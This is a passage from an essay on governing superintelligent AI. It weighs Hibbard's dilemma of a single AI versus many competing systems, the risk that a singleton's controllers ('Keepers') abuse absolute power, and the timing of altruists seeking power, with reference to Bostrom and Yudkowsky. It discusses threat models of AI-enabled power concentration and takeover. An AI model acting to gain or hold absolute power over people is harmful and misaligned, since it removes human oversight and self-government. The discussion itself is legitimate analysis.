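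Hibbard faces a similar choice between one superintelligent AI system and many, and calls it "a real dilemma". He finds it hard to be confident that many competing systems would help people rather than harm them, because their interactions are difficult to predict. A single system would have absolute power over humanity, and its controllers would be greatly tempted to abuse that power.

Limits on the singleton's powers would reduce the danger. It could enforce a short list of rules, such as the one about giving, and leave everything else to smaller governments, with courts and elections that it couldn't abolish. But if others can overrule it more easily, so can the Keepers, especially once they own most of the world.

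Timing makes the problem worse, because Givers who begin with most of the wealth could insist on such rules at the start, while Givers with 0.8% of it could only ask for them. Altruists who accept Bostrom's argument therefore have a reason to want power soon, before less scrupulous people get it. Under Yudkowsky's rule, people should distrust this kind of thought. Altruists could follow the rule and still campaign openly for a treaty or a world parliament, but they might lose the vote.
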